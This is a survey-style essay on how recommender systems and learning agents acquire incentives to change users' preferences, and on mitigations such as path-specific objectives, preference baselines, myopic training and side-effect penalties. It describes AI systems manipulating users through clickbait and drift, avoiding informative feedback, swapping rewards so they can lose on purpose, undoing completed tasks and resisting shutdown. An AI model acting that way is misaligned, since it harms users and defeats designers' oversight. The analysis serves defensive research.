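Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often an advantage. Applied to preferences, it would let a cooking assistant serve a dish that its user had unexpectedly come to love, whereas a penalty tied to her initial tastes would discourage the assistant from serving it. But if the designers freeze preferences at their current values for each new decision, every accidental shift becomes the starting point for the next, and small shifts can add up to a large one without ever lowering the assistant's score.

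### Drift without an incentive

The larger experiment uses a simulated news service from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who get articles they like return more often, and by assumption, users become more interested in whatever topic the service recommends. Small neural networks learn to predict clicks. Every ten steps, population-based training replaces the worst networks with copies of the best.

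That selection step creates the incentive. A network that learns only from the current click is not rewarded for changing its users, but under selection, a network whose users have become more predictable scores better and is copied more often. In the original study by Krueger and colleagues, selection made predictions more accurate and users' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only in networks that were more than 60 percent accurate, which suggests that the problem grows as recommenders improve.

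Farquhar and colleagues treat users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, because they think a company may build loyalty by giving good service. They then change the score used to select networks. One version scores each network as if interests had stayed at their starting values, another uses the interests that would have developed under random recommendations, and a third assumes that each user's interest in their favorite topic grows slightly at every step.

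Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts. The version based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as much as before, and training time increased by less than 15 percent.

However, interests continued to drift. Even a random policy caused some drift, because users in this simulation grow fonder of any topic they see. An accurate recommender causes more, because it finds a user's favorite topic and shows it repeatedly. The designers want accuracy, so they cannot remove this drift by no longer rewarding accurate predictions. The path-specific objective removes only the additional drift that comes from selecting networks whose users have become predictable.

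The environment is therefore unstable in the sense defined earlier, and removing the incentive does not make it safe. Since Krueger and colleagues wrote the growing fondness into the simulation, the result shows only that this can happen. Farquhar and colleagues give a more troubling example, in which the content that most interests a user, given his present view of the world, may also radicalize him. In that case, a recommender that showed him what interested him most would radicalize him even if it had no incentive to do so.

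Krueger and colleagues point out that a system with no incentive to change preferences differs from one with an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer a system with neither incentive, because they don't want it to block changes that come from good arguments or evidence. Carroll and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion from the simulation. Many real settings seem unstable to them, so they include accidental changes in their own definition of an influence incentive. The disagreement is largely about whether the remaining changes are mostly harmless, which neither simulation can show.

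### Effects that no experiment can isolate

The path-specific objective also requires a quantity that a company usually can't measure, however many experiments it runs. Suppose a good recommendation makes a reader more loyal, so she visits more often. Her extra visits bring more clicks, which the objective should count. They also expose her to more articles, which change her tastes, and the objective should leave out the additional clicks that result from this change.

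To separate the two effects, the company would have to know how much she would click if she visited as often as she does now but her tastes had developed as they would have with fewer visits. No experiment can put her in that situation, because each reader has only one history of visits. The company could compare readers who received different recommendations, but each reader's tastes would still reflect how often that reader had visited.

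In the diagram, loyalty lies both on a path to the reward that the objective allows and on one that it blocks. Farquhar and colleagues rely on a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, which shows that experiments alone cannot identify the effect when the paths share a point like this. This problem does not arise for effects over a single time step. Over several steps, researchers have to assume how outcomes in different imagined situations relate to each other. They can build these assumptions into a simulation, but for real readers they have to take them on trust. In some cases, weaker assumptions would still give upper and lower bounds on the effect.

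A poor estimate does not restore the incentive. As long as the estimate doesn't depend on the action, the path from the action through preferences to the reward stays blocked. But with a poor estimate, the system may serve tastes that differ from both the reader's real tastes and the ones she would have had under the default.

### Frozen models and counterfactual instructions

Several earlier proposals fit the same scheme with different defaults. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of for real clicks. The recommender can't change this frozen model, so changing the user's preferences doesn't increase its reward. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, this holds the delicate state fixed.

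Everitt and colleagues require the model to predict what the original user would click, without the influence of earlier posts. An ordinary click log doesn't meet this condition because it records people whom the recommender has already influenced. They suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the service offered it on its own. *Discovering Agents*, a 2022 paper on recognizing goal-directed systems from causal evidence, challenges the claim that the redesigned recommender is safe. It finds that, under one plausible reading of the design, the recommender's behavior would still adapt to changes in how people respond to its influence. This could happen, for instance, if engineers fitted the click model to data from influenced users. The arrows in the original diagram would all be correct, but the diagram would omit how one part of the system came to depend on another.

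A similar problem arises for assistants that learn what to do by asking people. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts outside the agent's control. They give the example of an agent told to follow instructions that someone will write and put in an envelope in an hour. The agent could write the instructions itself. If it must instead follow the instructions that the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by writing its own.

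Armstrong and colleagues test the idea with a simulated child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The agent moves around a small grid with a mother, a father, some money and a stethoscope. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, reaching the stethoscope gives 1 if medicine is, and each move subtracts 0.1. The ordinary agent adopts whatever career the first parent it asks recommends, and treats the two careers as equally likely to be right if it asks neither parent. The counterfactual agent adopts the career the mother would have recommended if it had gone straight to her, so her answer is correct by definition.

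| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother for an answer it could predict, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids both parents and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father because he is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

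When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent gives itself a higher score if it never finds out what they would say. That score is 4.9, because without an answer the agent gives the banker's reward half the weight. This resembles an assistant that avoids asking its user a question because an honest answer would make its job harder.

The 2.45 in the last row counts as a failure only because the designers decided that the mother's answer was correct. A counterfactual instruction prevents the agent from choosing whom to believe, but someone still has to make that choice in advance. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly open to manipulation. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to decide a great deal beforehand, which is hard when a user's wishes are still developing.

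They also consider a weaker safeguard, which requires only that the agent's actions leave the expected result of learning unchanged. This safeguard can fail badly. In their example, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, with a reward for winning. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards, so that it will earn its reward when the other side wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the expected result is the same. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

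### Three effects of a shorter horizon

Designers could also train the system to optimize over fewer future steps, which doesn't require modeling preferences. Carroll and colleagues find that this can affect the system's influence in three ways, some of which may increase it while others reduce it.

A shorter horizon makes some influence impossible to learn. If changing a person's mind takes ten steps, a system trained on five-step episodes cannot complete the change. A shorter horizon also makes influence less worthwhile, because changing someone often lowers reward at first and raises it later, as in Bob's case and the accompanying theorem on long horizons. However, a shorter horizon can also leave the later downsides of influence out of training, which makes harmful influence more attractive.

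Clickbait is the standard example of hidden harm, because readers become disillusioned only after they click. Suppose a trusting reader gives 3 points for clickbait and 2 for a proper article. After one piece of clickbait, she is permanently disillusioned and gives 1 point for anything.

| Policy over ten steps | Actual total | Total if her trust is held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Proper articles throughout | 20 | 20 |
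| Proper articles, then clickbait at the last step | 21 | 21 |
| Clickbait throughout | 12 | 30 |

A system with a horizon of one step picks clickbait immediately, because 3 points is more than 2, and ends up with 12 points. A system that plans for all ten steps saves clickbait for the last step, when there are no later points to lose. A system that looks only two steps ahead but makes a new plan at every step never shows clickbait, so in this case looking one step further is enough to protect the reader. Its best plan is always a proper article now and clickbait next, for 5 points, but at the next step it makes a new plan that again begins with a proper article.

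The last column shows that path-specific training can make the same mistake for a different reason. Cutting the path through preferences removes the reward for exploiting people, but also the penalty for disappointing them. If designers include trust in the delicate state, the training score is calculated as if the reader trusts the system no matter what it does to her, so showing her clickbait throughout scores highest. In the comparison by Carroll and colleagues, objectives based on initial or natural preferences also lead to clickbait.

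Designers can avoid this by treating trust as robust, as Farquhar and colleagues did with loyalty. The system then has an incentive to keep its readers' trust, but also to gain more trust than it deserves. The path-specific approach therefore works only as well as designers separate what the system may influence for gain from what it may not. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that drawing this line is a complicated ethical decision.

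Lengthening the horizon has its own risks. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and succeeded. They warn that longer horizons could also give a recommender an incentive to build addictive habits in users, since these take longer to form. A company that adjusts the horizon to remove one kind of influence may therefore introduce another, and would have to test for both.

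### Keeping a system myopic

A designer who wants a short horizon may not get one just by setting it in the code. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to the current reward but takes a full point from the next one. An agent that counts only the current reward should therefore always defect. Cooperating stands for giving up reward now to create better conditions later, as a recommender would if it spent time changing its users.

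Agents trained with a basic learning method defected, as intended. When the researchers added population-based training, many agents in large populations learned to cooperate, even though the reward was the same. Selection favored agents with good results at the end of each interval, and those results depended on earlier moves. Q-learning sometimes failed even without selection. In three of five runs, its agents cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. An agent that is cooperating now has usually just cooperated, so its current reward tends to be high, and Q-learning wrongly credits the current move for it.

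Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, in which many learners train in parallel and move to a different copy of the environment at each step, so when one learner improves its environment, another benefits. In the game, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, though some small populations still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. It did not work well in the simulated news service.

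Farquhar and colleagues explain the failure by treating context swapping as a limited form of their own method, in which the other copies of the environment serve as the default. Each learner eventually returns to a copy it has already influenced, so the incentive is weaker but still present. The copies also diverge, so they are a poor guide to what would have happened to any particular user. In their experiment, context swapping at first slowed the networks' learning, and with it the drift in users' interests. Later it made the networks more accurate, and the drift became larger.

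Newer work on AI agents gives some evidence that the training horizon matters. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) trains transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to gather information before they act. Those trained on a one-step reward behaved most like a policy that considers only the immediate value of new information. Those trained on final outcomes came closest to the best long-term plan, and extending the horizon moved the networks from the first behavior toward the second. The tasks were controlled and had no user whose tastes could change, so the results show that a training horizon can shape an agent's planning, but not that a short one protects people from having their preferences changed.

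*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) applies the principle of removing incentives to a system that only answers questions. It requires that no part of training reward an answer for what happens after people receive it, including the objective, the update rule, and the choice of which saved version of the model to keep. Including that choice is sensible because, in experiments by Krueger and colleagues, the incentive came back through the selection of whole networks. But a predictor trained this way could still change people's minds as a side effect of its answers.

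*MONA* (2025) tries to keep the safety of a short horizon without losing the benefits of foresight. The system optimizes only its immediate reward, but that reward has two parts:

r = rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the ordinary reward for the step and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The system can then learn to take useful first steps toward a distant goal, but it gains nothing from a long plan whose point the overseer can't see. In the clickbait example, an overseer who expected the reader to lose trust could subtract more than the one point that clickbait gains, and the system would choose the proper article.

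*MONA* presents this as a trade in which the system has less opportunity to exploit its reward over many steps but can still do so within a single step, where the problem should be easier to address. A recommender could still win approval with an article that looks improving but isn't. The approach also requires the overseer to judge the future effects of each step. For a news service, the overseer would have to decide, for example, whether an article that hardens a reader's political views has improved her prospects, which is the kind of judgment Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to avoid.

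## Choosing the baseline for comparison

The safe-shift penalty and the path-specific objective both need an estimate of the preferences a person would have had otherwise. "Otherwise" could mean that her tastes stayed as they were, that she never used the service, or that she used it with a different feed. Her preferences can differ greatly across these baselines, so a recommender that looks harmless compared with one may look harmful compared with another.

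### One reader and four baselines

Suppose a reader's interest in politics is 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, when she joins a news service, and 0.6 a year later. There was an election that year, and without the service her interest would have reached 0.5 through conversations and television. It would have reached 0.4 if the service had shown her random articles, and 0.55 if it had shown her the newest articles first. Let the penalty be the size of the gap between her actual interest and the baseline. The last column gives the penalty for a rival service that hides most political news and so keeps her interest at 0.2.

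| Baseline | Interest under the baseline | Penalty if she ends at 0.6 | Penalty if the service holds her at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| No service | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Random articles | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Newest articles first | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The service that hid an election from her has a penalty of zero only when the baseline is her initial preferences. With the random baseline, the two services have equal penalties, because one took her as far above 0.4 as the other left her below it. With no service as the baseline, the rival's penalty is three times the first service's, and with the newest-first feed it is seven times. Two designers who agree on everything that happened to the reader could therefore still prefer different services because they chose different baselines.

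The distance formula of Carroll and colleagues would give different figures because it keeps the sign of the difference. For one political article, measured against no service, it gives 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 for the first service and 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 for the rival, which is a bonus instead of a penalty. The unsigned gap is easier to follow and depends on the baseline in the same way.

### Initial preferences and inaction

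The simplest baseline is the person's initial preferences, held fixed. Designers can estimate them from her early choices, without simulating how her preferences would have developed without the system. But a girl who joins a video service at thirteen will want different things at eighteen, and this baseline penalizes the service for every difference. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system trained only to minimize this distance would act to keep its users' preferences static.

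It is also unclear which moment counts as "initial." Most users of a new recommender have already used an older one, which may have pushed their tastes to extremes. If the reader was at 0.2 when she joined and the old recommender had moved her to 0.6 before anyone thought of a penalty, a baseline that starts today is 0.6, and the new recommender is judged against preferences the old one shaped. Carroll and colleagues propose working backward. One model estimates her original preferences from her later choices, and another simulates how those preferences would have developed under a different policy from her first day. This works only to the extent that her later choices still reflect her original preferences.

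The inaction baseline is how the user would have changed if the system had done nothing. Comparing against it keeps changes caused by the user's age, friends or the news out of the penalty, so it comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "the change the system caused". But a user can change for the worse without the system. Suppose a man is developing a gambling habit and a support chatbot helps him lose interest in betting. The chatbot would be penalized for moving him away from the baseline, while a chatbot that did nothing would not.

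Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that doing nothing is a safe policy for a cleaning robot, but probably means a crash for a system driving a car on a highway. A therapy chatbot that stops responding in the middle of a user's crisis could likewise cause harm.

Using the average outcome as the baseline causes a further difficulty when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose that without the service, half of the readers like her would have ended at 0.3 and half at 0.7, depending on whom they happened to talk to. A service that left this pattern unchanged would be penalized because every reader would still be 0.2 away from the average of 0.5, while a service that pushed them all to 0.5 would have no penalty, even though it had made every reader the same.

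Lindner and colleagues describe the general form of this problem. When small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, a strong penalty discourages the agent from doing anything, while a weak one permits harmful effects as well as harmless ones. A partial remedy is to describe the world more coarsely, such as by tracking a reader's interest in politics rather than in each story. But a coarse description can hide the change that matters, because someone who reads parliamentary reports and someone who reads conspiracy theories may both score 0.6 for interest in politics.

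### Random content and the ideal user

The random recommender has one advantage as a stand-in for the ideal user, who can see and weigh everything and controls her own tastes: it gives users a roughly accurate impression of the whole catalogue. This matters because a recommender's selection shapes what users believe is available, and in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, users adapt their tastes to what they expect to see later. With a random selection, no policy steers them through that belief.

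A random sample still covers only a small part of what is available. On a service with a million videos, a hundred of them about bookbinding, a user who watches 50 random videos a day for a year sees 18,250 and can expect about two on bookbinding. The ideal user would know about all hundred and might have taken up the craft. Under the random baseline, the actual user's interest stays near zero, so a recommender that introduced her to bookbinding would incur a penalty for a change that the ideal user might have chosen.

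Users can also see an item without weighing it. In the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues, users grow fonder of any topic they see, so random content changes them by mere exposure. A random feed also gives a user less control than an ordinary one, because her clicks don't affect what comes next. A real person might stop using it within a week. Her preferences would then develop much as they would have without the service, and the random baseline would become the inaction baseline.

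A random recommender draws from a catalogue that earlier recommenders may have shaped. If creators have learned that outrage gets clicks, and 40 percent of uploads are now written to provoke it, then about 40 percent of the random feed will be too. Random selection removes the current recommender's objective from each choice, but not the effect of earlier recommenders on what people make. The random feed is therefore a fair approximation to a neutral sample of the current supply, but it poorly approximates a person who has considered all of it.

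### Trusted policies, assumed drift and chronological feeds

Designers can also compare a system with a trusted default policy, such as the human tutor that Kanwal and Tran suggest for educational software. This compares two ways of doing a job, which is often more sensible than comparing the job with not doing it. Lindner and colleagues point out that experts can sometimes write a safe policy by hand, though this can be slow and isn't always feasible.

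A company could save that time by using its previous recommender as the baseline, but small shifts could then add up across releases. Suppose each new release moves readers' interest in politics 0.05 further than the one before. No release has a penalty above 0.05, but after eight such releases, readers end up 0.4 away from where the first version would have left them.

Designers can do without a comparison policy by writing down a rule for how tastes usually develop and using that as the baseline, as Farquhar and colleagues did in one version of their news experiment. The rule takes little computation, and nothing the system does can alter it, but it ignores everything particular to the person. Suppose the rule adds 0.05 a month to a reader's interest in politics during a campaign, which takes her from 0.2 to 0.5 in six months. In the fifth month a scandal disgusts her, and on her own she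 would have fallen back to 0.2. If the service keeps her at 0.5 with a stream of provocations, its penalty is zero because her interest matches the baseline.

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Companies can run one easily, and many people have used one, so it is less hypothetical than the other baselines. It has probably been the most common comparison in research on social media. Huszár and colleagues, for example, used it in 2021 to study how Twitter's ranking affected the reach of political content. A chronological feed also lets users choose their sources, which is some reason to think it represents what they want.

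The Knight Institute's *Exploring Algorithmic Amplification* gives a chronological feed as an example of a "nonalgorithmic" system. But sorting by time is also an algorithm, and it favors accounts that post often. Suppose a user follows nine accounts that each post twice a day and a partisan campaigner who posts 42 times a day. The campaigner's posts make up 70 percent of her chronological feed. If that feed is the baseline, a recommender that showed her fewer of his posts would be departing from it.

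The effect of sorting by time also depends on the platform's design. On a site divided into topic communities, the newest posts come from communities the user chose to join, while on an open site they could come from almost anyone. Sorting by time has no clear meaning for a chatbot, which has no queue of posts to sort.

### Blocking changes and undoing them

Researchers in AI safety had already met the problem of baselines in work on side effects, such as a robot that breaks a vase on its way across a room. Carroll and colleagues note that their safe shifts correspond to the baselines in that work. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give an agent the following reward at each step:

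r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here r is the reward for the task, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state is from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Three choices of s′ are compared.

- The *starting state* is the world as it was when the agent began. For preferences, this is the initial-preference baseline.
- *Inaction* is the world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing all along.
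- *Stepwise inaction* is the world as it would be if the agent had behaved as it did until its last action and had then done nothing. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced this version.

Using the starting state as the baseline gives the agent a reason to block changes that would have happened anyway, which researchers call *interference*. Turner and colleagues note that this baseline can penalize even the movement of a clock's hands. Krakovna and colleagues tested for interference in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent has to reach a certain square and can do so just as quickly without touching the dish. On a scale where 1 is ideal behavior and 0 is taking the customer's food, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline and either of the two distance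 measures that reflect the size of a change, the agent scored 0, because eating the sushi is irreversible and the penalty gives the agent enough reason to prevent it. Both inaction baselines brought the score close to 1. The service that hides an election to keep a reader at 0.2 interferes in the same way.

The inaction baseline causes a different fault, called *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes changes it has already made. In another simulation, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would be in pieces, so every step with an intact vase departs from the baseline. With most versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 on this task.

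The vase example also works with a person's tastes in place of the vase. Suppose a service shows a woman a beginner's chess lesson, and her interest in chess rises from 0.1 to 0.8, when it would otherwise have stayed at 0.1. The service receives a one-time reward of 2 when she buys a chess course. Under the inaction baseline, it also receives a penalty of 0.7 for each month that her interest stays at 0.8.

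| Plan over twelve months | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Never show her chess | 0 | 0 |
| Sell the course and leave her interest alone | 2 − 12 × 0.7 = −6.4 | 2 − 0.7 = 1.3 |
| Sell the course, then put her off chess after a month | 2 − 0.7 = 1.3 | 2 − 0.7 − 0.7 = 0.6 |

Under the inaction baseline, the best plan is to sell her the course and then put her off chess, perhaps with dull lessons and opponents she can't beat. The stepwise baseline prevents this. It penalizes the service once for creating her interest in chess. From then on, that interest is part of the baseline, so putting her off the game would add another 0.7 to the penalty.

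If the example is online betting instead of chess, all the figures stay the same, and under the stepwise baseline the service loses 0.7 by helping her to stop. The penalty now discourages the service from reversing a change that it caused last month. The path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues, with preferences frozen again at every decision, has a milder form of this weakness, since it gives the system no reason to repair the damage.

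Lindner and colleagues argue that a good baseline would permit some offsetting and prevent the rest. In an example they take from later work by Krakovna, an agent opens the front door to go shopping. It should close the door behind it, because the open door was only a means to the errand and the wind may knock something over. But the agent that rescued the vase should not put it back on the belt, because an unbroken vase was the reason for the task. They know of no baseline that makes this distinction, and they call for a new one. One proposal is to keep the inaction baseline and reward the agent in every state where the task remains done. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore the harm that such states can do, and that it gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off.

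The distinction is harder to draw for preferences. People could disagree about whether the woman's love of chess was the purpose of the service or a by-product of selling a course. Rewarding the service for every month that she still enjoys chess would stop it from spoiling the game for her, but would also create an incentive to keep her playing when she wanted to do something else.

The stepwise baseline needs an addition to catch slow changes. If a lesson today leads to a passion in six months, comparing the person's tastes tomorrow with and without the lesson will show almost nothing, and by the time the passion appears, it is already part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would follow from the states with and without the action if the agent did nothing further, and compare those futures. This is manageable on a small grid, but a recommender would have to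 forecast months of changes in a person's preferences for every article it considers.

### Inaction in a service people use every day

All this assumes that doing nothing has a definite meaning. Krakovna and colleagues define it as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Under an earlier definition, the baseline is a world in which nobody ever switched the agent on. Lindner and colleagues note that the two can differ, because an agent's mere presence may affect its surroundings.

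The two baselines differ a great deal for a service that is part of daily life. Suppose the reader's interest would have reached 0.5 if she had never joined the news service. Her local political group now organizes its meetings there, so if the service shut down tomorrow, she would lose touch with the group and her interest would fall to 0.3. If her interest is 0.6 with the service, the penalty is 0.1 against the first baseline and 0.3 against the second. Part of the second penalty reflects her dependence on the service more than anything it has shown her.

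The comparison also depends on how many other people lose the service in the baseline. If only one user had never joined, her friends would still talk about what they saw there, and some of its influence would reach her through them. If the service had never existed, her friends would have different interests too, and newspapers might have more readers. An experiment that takes the service away from a few thousand people can inform only the first comparison.

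An idle baseline may also be so bad that almost any harm goes unpenalized. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent drives along a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car then carries no penalty, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Similarly, if a companion chatbot's sudden silence would devastate a lonely user, the chatbot could do her a fair amount of harm without leaving her worse off than under the baseline.

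Other AI systems complicate the baseline further. A reader without one news service will probably open another. Suppose that either of two services would bring her to 0.9, and that with neither she would have reached 0.5. If each company's baseline assumes that she would otherwise have used its competitor, each has a penalty of zero. The industry could then move its users a long way without any one company appearing to have moved them. Removing every such service from the baseline avoids this, but the baseline then describes a world nobody has observed for years.

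The debate on social media faces the same difficulty with the term "algorithmic amplification". The Knight Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* explains the term as extra reach compared with what content would have had "under some other neutral baseline", but leaves that baseline unspecified. Researchers have compared ranked feeds with chronological feeds, other recommenders, random recommendations and having no platform at all. In *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?* (2022), Stray, Thorburn and Bengani doubted that lawmakers should use the word, because its meaning is not always clear. Their *Making Amplification Measurable* (2023) lists three common readings: a comparison with a baseline algorithm, mere distribution, and a lack of user agency. In the second sense, a platform "amplifies" any post it distributes, even one that would have spread further in a chronological feed.

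The 2024 formalism from Carroll's group depends on an inaction policy, which the group concedes is hard to pin down in practice. The group still finds it useful for analyzing what different objectives encourage, and argues that designers should be more careful about influence where nobody can say what inaction would be. That advice is reasonable, but it does not provide the number required to calculate a penalty.

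### Value judgments and the price of zero

Critics can object that every baseline contains the sort of value judgment it was supposed to avoid. Turner and colleagues come close to saying this when they argue that each baseline rests on a different assumption about how the world came to be arranged in a way that serves people's goals. Using the starting state assumes that things are well arranged at the outset. Using inaction assumes that processes already under way will arrange them well, and using stepwise inaction assumes that such processes, including people's responses to the agent, will keep doing so as the agent acts. Applied to preferences, the starting state assumes that a person's initial tastes are sound, inaction assumes that her upbringing, friends and newspapers would have improved them, and stepwise inaction assumes that she can be relied on to correct course after each thing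 the system does.

A baseline can describe what would happen by default, without implying that it ought to happen, as long as designers use it only to identify which preference changes a system caused. Once they penalize the system for those changes, they are treating the default as better, or at least safer, and a user who is glad their preferences changed may disagree.

Carroll and colleagues have a more practical answer. Current systems have no penalty for preference shifts, and they want to make explicit that there should be one. Omitting the penalty is not neutral either, because it produces the same score as using whatever preferences the system itself brought about as the baseline. The distance from that baseline is always zero. In the politics example, interests of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.95 would all score the same if clicks were equal. Someone who objects to the judgments in the other baselines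 should object to this one as well.

But this shows only that designers must choose a baseline, not that any rough baseline is better than a penalty of zero. In the sushi restaurant, adding a penalty with the wrong baseline took the agent's score from 0.8 to 0. Mixing several baselines as a hedge doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on which baselines are included. Averaging the plain gaps for the two baselines on Carroll and colleagues' list (initial preferences and random content) gives 0.3 for the service that brought the reader to 0.6 and 0.1 for the one that hid the election, which favors the second service. Averaging all four baselines gives about 0.19 and 0.21, which slightly favors the first.

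A better choice of penalty weight wouldn't remove this dependence on the baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the method of Turner and colleagues and adjusts the weight at runtime to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. But Turner and colleagues' method still measures impact from a designated baseline action. For preferences, someone would presumably also have to specify which outcomes were undesirable.

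A rough baseline is easiest to justify when the candidate baselines agree. Suppose a third service brings the reader's interest in politics to 0.95. Its penalties under the four baselines, in the order of the table, are 0.75, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.4. Under every baseline, its penalty is higher than that of either other service. A designer who could not choose among the baselines would still have good reason to stop this service and investigate. The designer would have much weaker reason to train a recommender to close a gap of 0.1, since a different baseline might widen that gap to 0.3 or reverse it.

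## Measuring what a system has changed

A penalty for changing a reader's interest in politics depends on her current interest and the interest she would have had under the baseline. A company can't observe either directly. It can infer her current interest from the articles it offered her and the ones she opened, but it can't infer her baseline interest this way because she made no choices under the baseline. Errors in the two estimates can also add up. If the company estimates her current interest 0.1 too high and her baseline interest 0.1 too low, it will penalize the recommender by 0.2 for a change that never happened.

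Researchers can build a model of the user and simulate how that person's preferences would have developed without the system. This lets them estimate the change for each person before the system is released, but the estimate depends on assumptions about how people choose. Researchers can also assign systems to people at random and compare the groups. This requires fewer assumptions, but it measures only average effects, and only for systems people are already using.

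### From clicks to preferences

If designers knew how each slate changes a user's internal state, including her preferences, they could use the log of slates and choices to calculate the probability of each state. Designers don't know this for real people, so Carroll and colleagues (2022) train a neural network to approximate the calculation.

The network reads a user's past slates and choices and gives a probability for each set of preferences she might have at the next step. An assumed choice rule turns each possibility into a chance of picking each item on the next slate. Averaging over the possibilities gives a prediction:

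P(choice | slate, history) = Σ_u P(choice | u, slate) × P(u | history).

Suppose the network estimates a 70 percent chance that a reader is keen on politics, in which case she would pick the political article 90 percent of the time, and a 30 percent chance that she prefers sports, in which case she would pick it 20 percent of the time. The predicted probability that she picks the political article is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit users' actual choices. The training data contain no examples of preferences, so the network infers whatever preferences would explain the clicks if the choice rule were true.

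Even when a system predicts a reader's choices accurately, a wrong choice rule can lead it to infer the wrong preferences. Under the Boltzmann rule, the log odds that she picks a political article over a sports article equal β times the difference in their value to her, where β represents how reliably she picks what she likes. If she picks the political article 73 percent of the time, the log odds are about 1, so the difference in value is about 1 if β is 1 but only 0.25 if β is 4. If she picks it 88 percent of the time a year later, the log odds have doubled. Her preference for politics may have doubled, or she may have the same preference and be choosing more reliably. A clearer page layout could make her choices more reliable, and a designer who held β fixed would record this as a change in her preferences.

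Carroll and colleagues think that some assumption of this kind is almost necessary. The standard algorithm for learning both how a hidden state changes and how it affects behavior requires the changes to follow a linear rule and the designer to know how many dimensions the state has. Neither condition is likely to hold for people. Earlier simulations, including those by Krueger's group and by Kasirzadeh and Evans, took the complete rules of preference change as given, so a method that assumes only a choice rule assumes less than they did.

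Even with the right rule, different estimates of a reader's preferences can lead to the same prediction. One network might assign equal probability to her opening every political article and to her opening none, while another assigns all its probability to her being indifferent and opening half of them. Both give a probability of 0.5 that she opens the next one. A longer record of her choices would distinguish the two cases, but only if her preferences stayed the same while it was collected. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and report that it did no harm in their experiments, where preferences were points on a circle and the network's estimates had to be mixtures of a few bell-shaped curves. Real tastes have many more dimensions, so the problem may not be harmless outside those experiments.

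### Simulating a different recommender

To forecast a user's preferences under a new recommender, the designers start from her real history. The new recommender picks a slate of items, the network predicts the probability that she would choose each one, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. It adds the simulated slate and choice to her history and repeats the process. Running the simulation many times gives a distribution of the preferences she might have at any later date.

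Counterfactual preferences are harder to estimate because the simulation has to start from a reader's first day on the service. The model that works backward to her initial preferences can't recover the rest of her initial state. A new recommender could affect two readers differently if they joined with the same tastes but different expectations about what the service would show them. In Carroll and colleagues' tests, the counterfactual estimates were somewhat worse than the forecasts.

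The data came from 10,000 10-step sessions with the artificial users, of which Carroll and colleagues kept 2,500 for testing. In half of the sessions, the recommender picked at random from 72 slates, each concentrated on one part of the circle. In the other half, it showed an even spread of content 80 percent of the time and one of the 72 slates otherwise. The random recommender in the natural-preference baseline also shows an even spread, so the network's training data included a lot of behavior close to the baseline it had to predict. A commercial log comes mostly from recommenders built for engagement and might contain very little that resembles a random feed. Carroll and colleagues hope that a real company's log would cover many different past recommenders, which would reduce this problem.

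On the test sessions, the network predicted preferences about as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules of preference change. The wrong choice rule that Carroll and colleagues tried had mistaken values of β in different parts of the circle. It did little harm to the preference estimates but made the network worse at predicting choices. Companies can observe choices, so designers could try several rules and keep the one that predicts them best. This doesn't help when two rules predict equally well, as with the reader who picks politics 73 percent of the time. The test also kept the form of the rule the same. The artificial users still chose by the Boltzmann formula, and a person who clicks out of habit or boredom may not.

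### Errors in the estimated change

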